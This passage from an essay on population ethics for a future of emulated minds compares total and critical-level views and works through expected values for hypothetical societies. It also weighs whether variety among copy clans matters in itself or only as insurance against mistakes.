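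A mistake in population ethics could lose most of the value. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, the total view may call for vast numbers of minds with lower well-being, while a critical-level view may call for fewer minds with higher well-being. In the model, under the total view with a neutral income of 0.5, B achieves 4 percent of the value of A, and C achieves less than 0.1 percent. With a critical level of 1, A is worse than an empty world.

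Moorhouse warns against reading such percentages as a description of what life would be like. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. In Future C, for example, everyone has a comfortable life. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said of a society of humans and trillions of AI beings, "I have no clue what that good society looks like".

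One response to this uncertainty is to average over the possibilities. Suppose someone accepts the total view and thinks neutral incomes of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. The expected total is about 1,438 for A and 245 for B, so A ranks higher despite an even chance that nearly everyone in it has a bad life. B ranks higher only if the chance that subsistence lives are good is below about 39 percent. Averages like these depend mostly on whichever assumption involves the largest numbers, and many people would reject a gamble with such a bad possible outcome.

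A better argument for B is that it leaves time to find out whether more copies would live well. A government could hold the population at 100, run the test with guaranteed upkeep, and allow more copies if their lives turned out well. Moving from A to B would be far worse, since it would mean ending most of the population or waiting for them to die. But waiting to allow more copies means losing the value of the lives that don't happen in the meantime, which could be large if the economy grows quickly. B's voters might also never lift the limit, whatever the test found, because doing so would take away nine tenths of their income.

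### Is variety good in itself?

Every standard in the table rates 10,000 copies of one person the same as copies of 10,000 different people, as long as their incomes are the same. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists the balance between similarity and diversity among the things a future society could get wrong. People who want variety may value it for its own sake, or only because it protects against other mistakes.

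Hong tries to explain the appeal of diversity without treating it as a separate value. In one of his examples, a nature preserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall would produce twice as much total well-being, yet many people would save the bears. Hong attributes this to fairness towards a group that has less.

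Hong's explanation covers only groups that already exist. He holds that populations containing different groups can't be compared, because otherwise one could improve the world by dividing a population into new groups and slightly oppressing one of them. His theory may give a reason to protect a small clan of emulations, but it gives no reason to scan a new kind of person. Nor does it support the view that a society with a thousand originals is better than one with a single original if everyone is equally happy in both.

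The insurance argument depends on being able to learn. Suppose each clan has an even chance of a neutral income of 0.5 or 1.5, independently of the others. A population of 10,000 from one clan has a total well-being of either 6,931 or -4,055. If the same population is split equally among 100 clans, the total will probably be within about 550 of the average, 1,438. Variety makes the result less extreme but doesn't change the expected total.

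Variety among clans becomes much more valuable if somebody can find out which clans are happy. About 50 of the 100 would be, and a society that made new copies of only those could reach 6,931 with near certainty. A society whose only clan was unhappy could do no better than stop copying it. The benefit requires clans that differ in how they experience life, honest ways to measure that experience, and a government or market that acts on the results.

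Valuing variety as insurance and valuing it for its own sake lead to different choices once we know how the clans have turned out. If one clan proved slightly happier than all the others and posed no special risk, the insurance argument would allow it to replace them. Someone who would still keep the other clans, even if that meant a little less happiness, values variety for its own sake.
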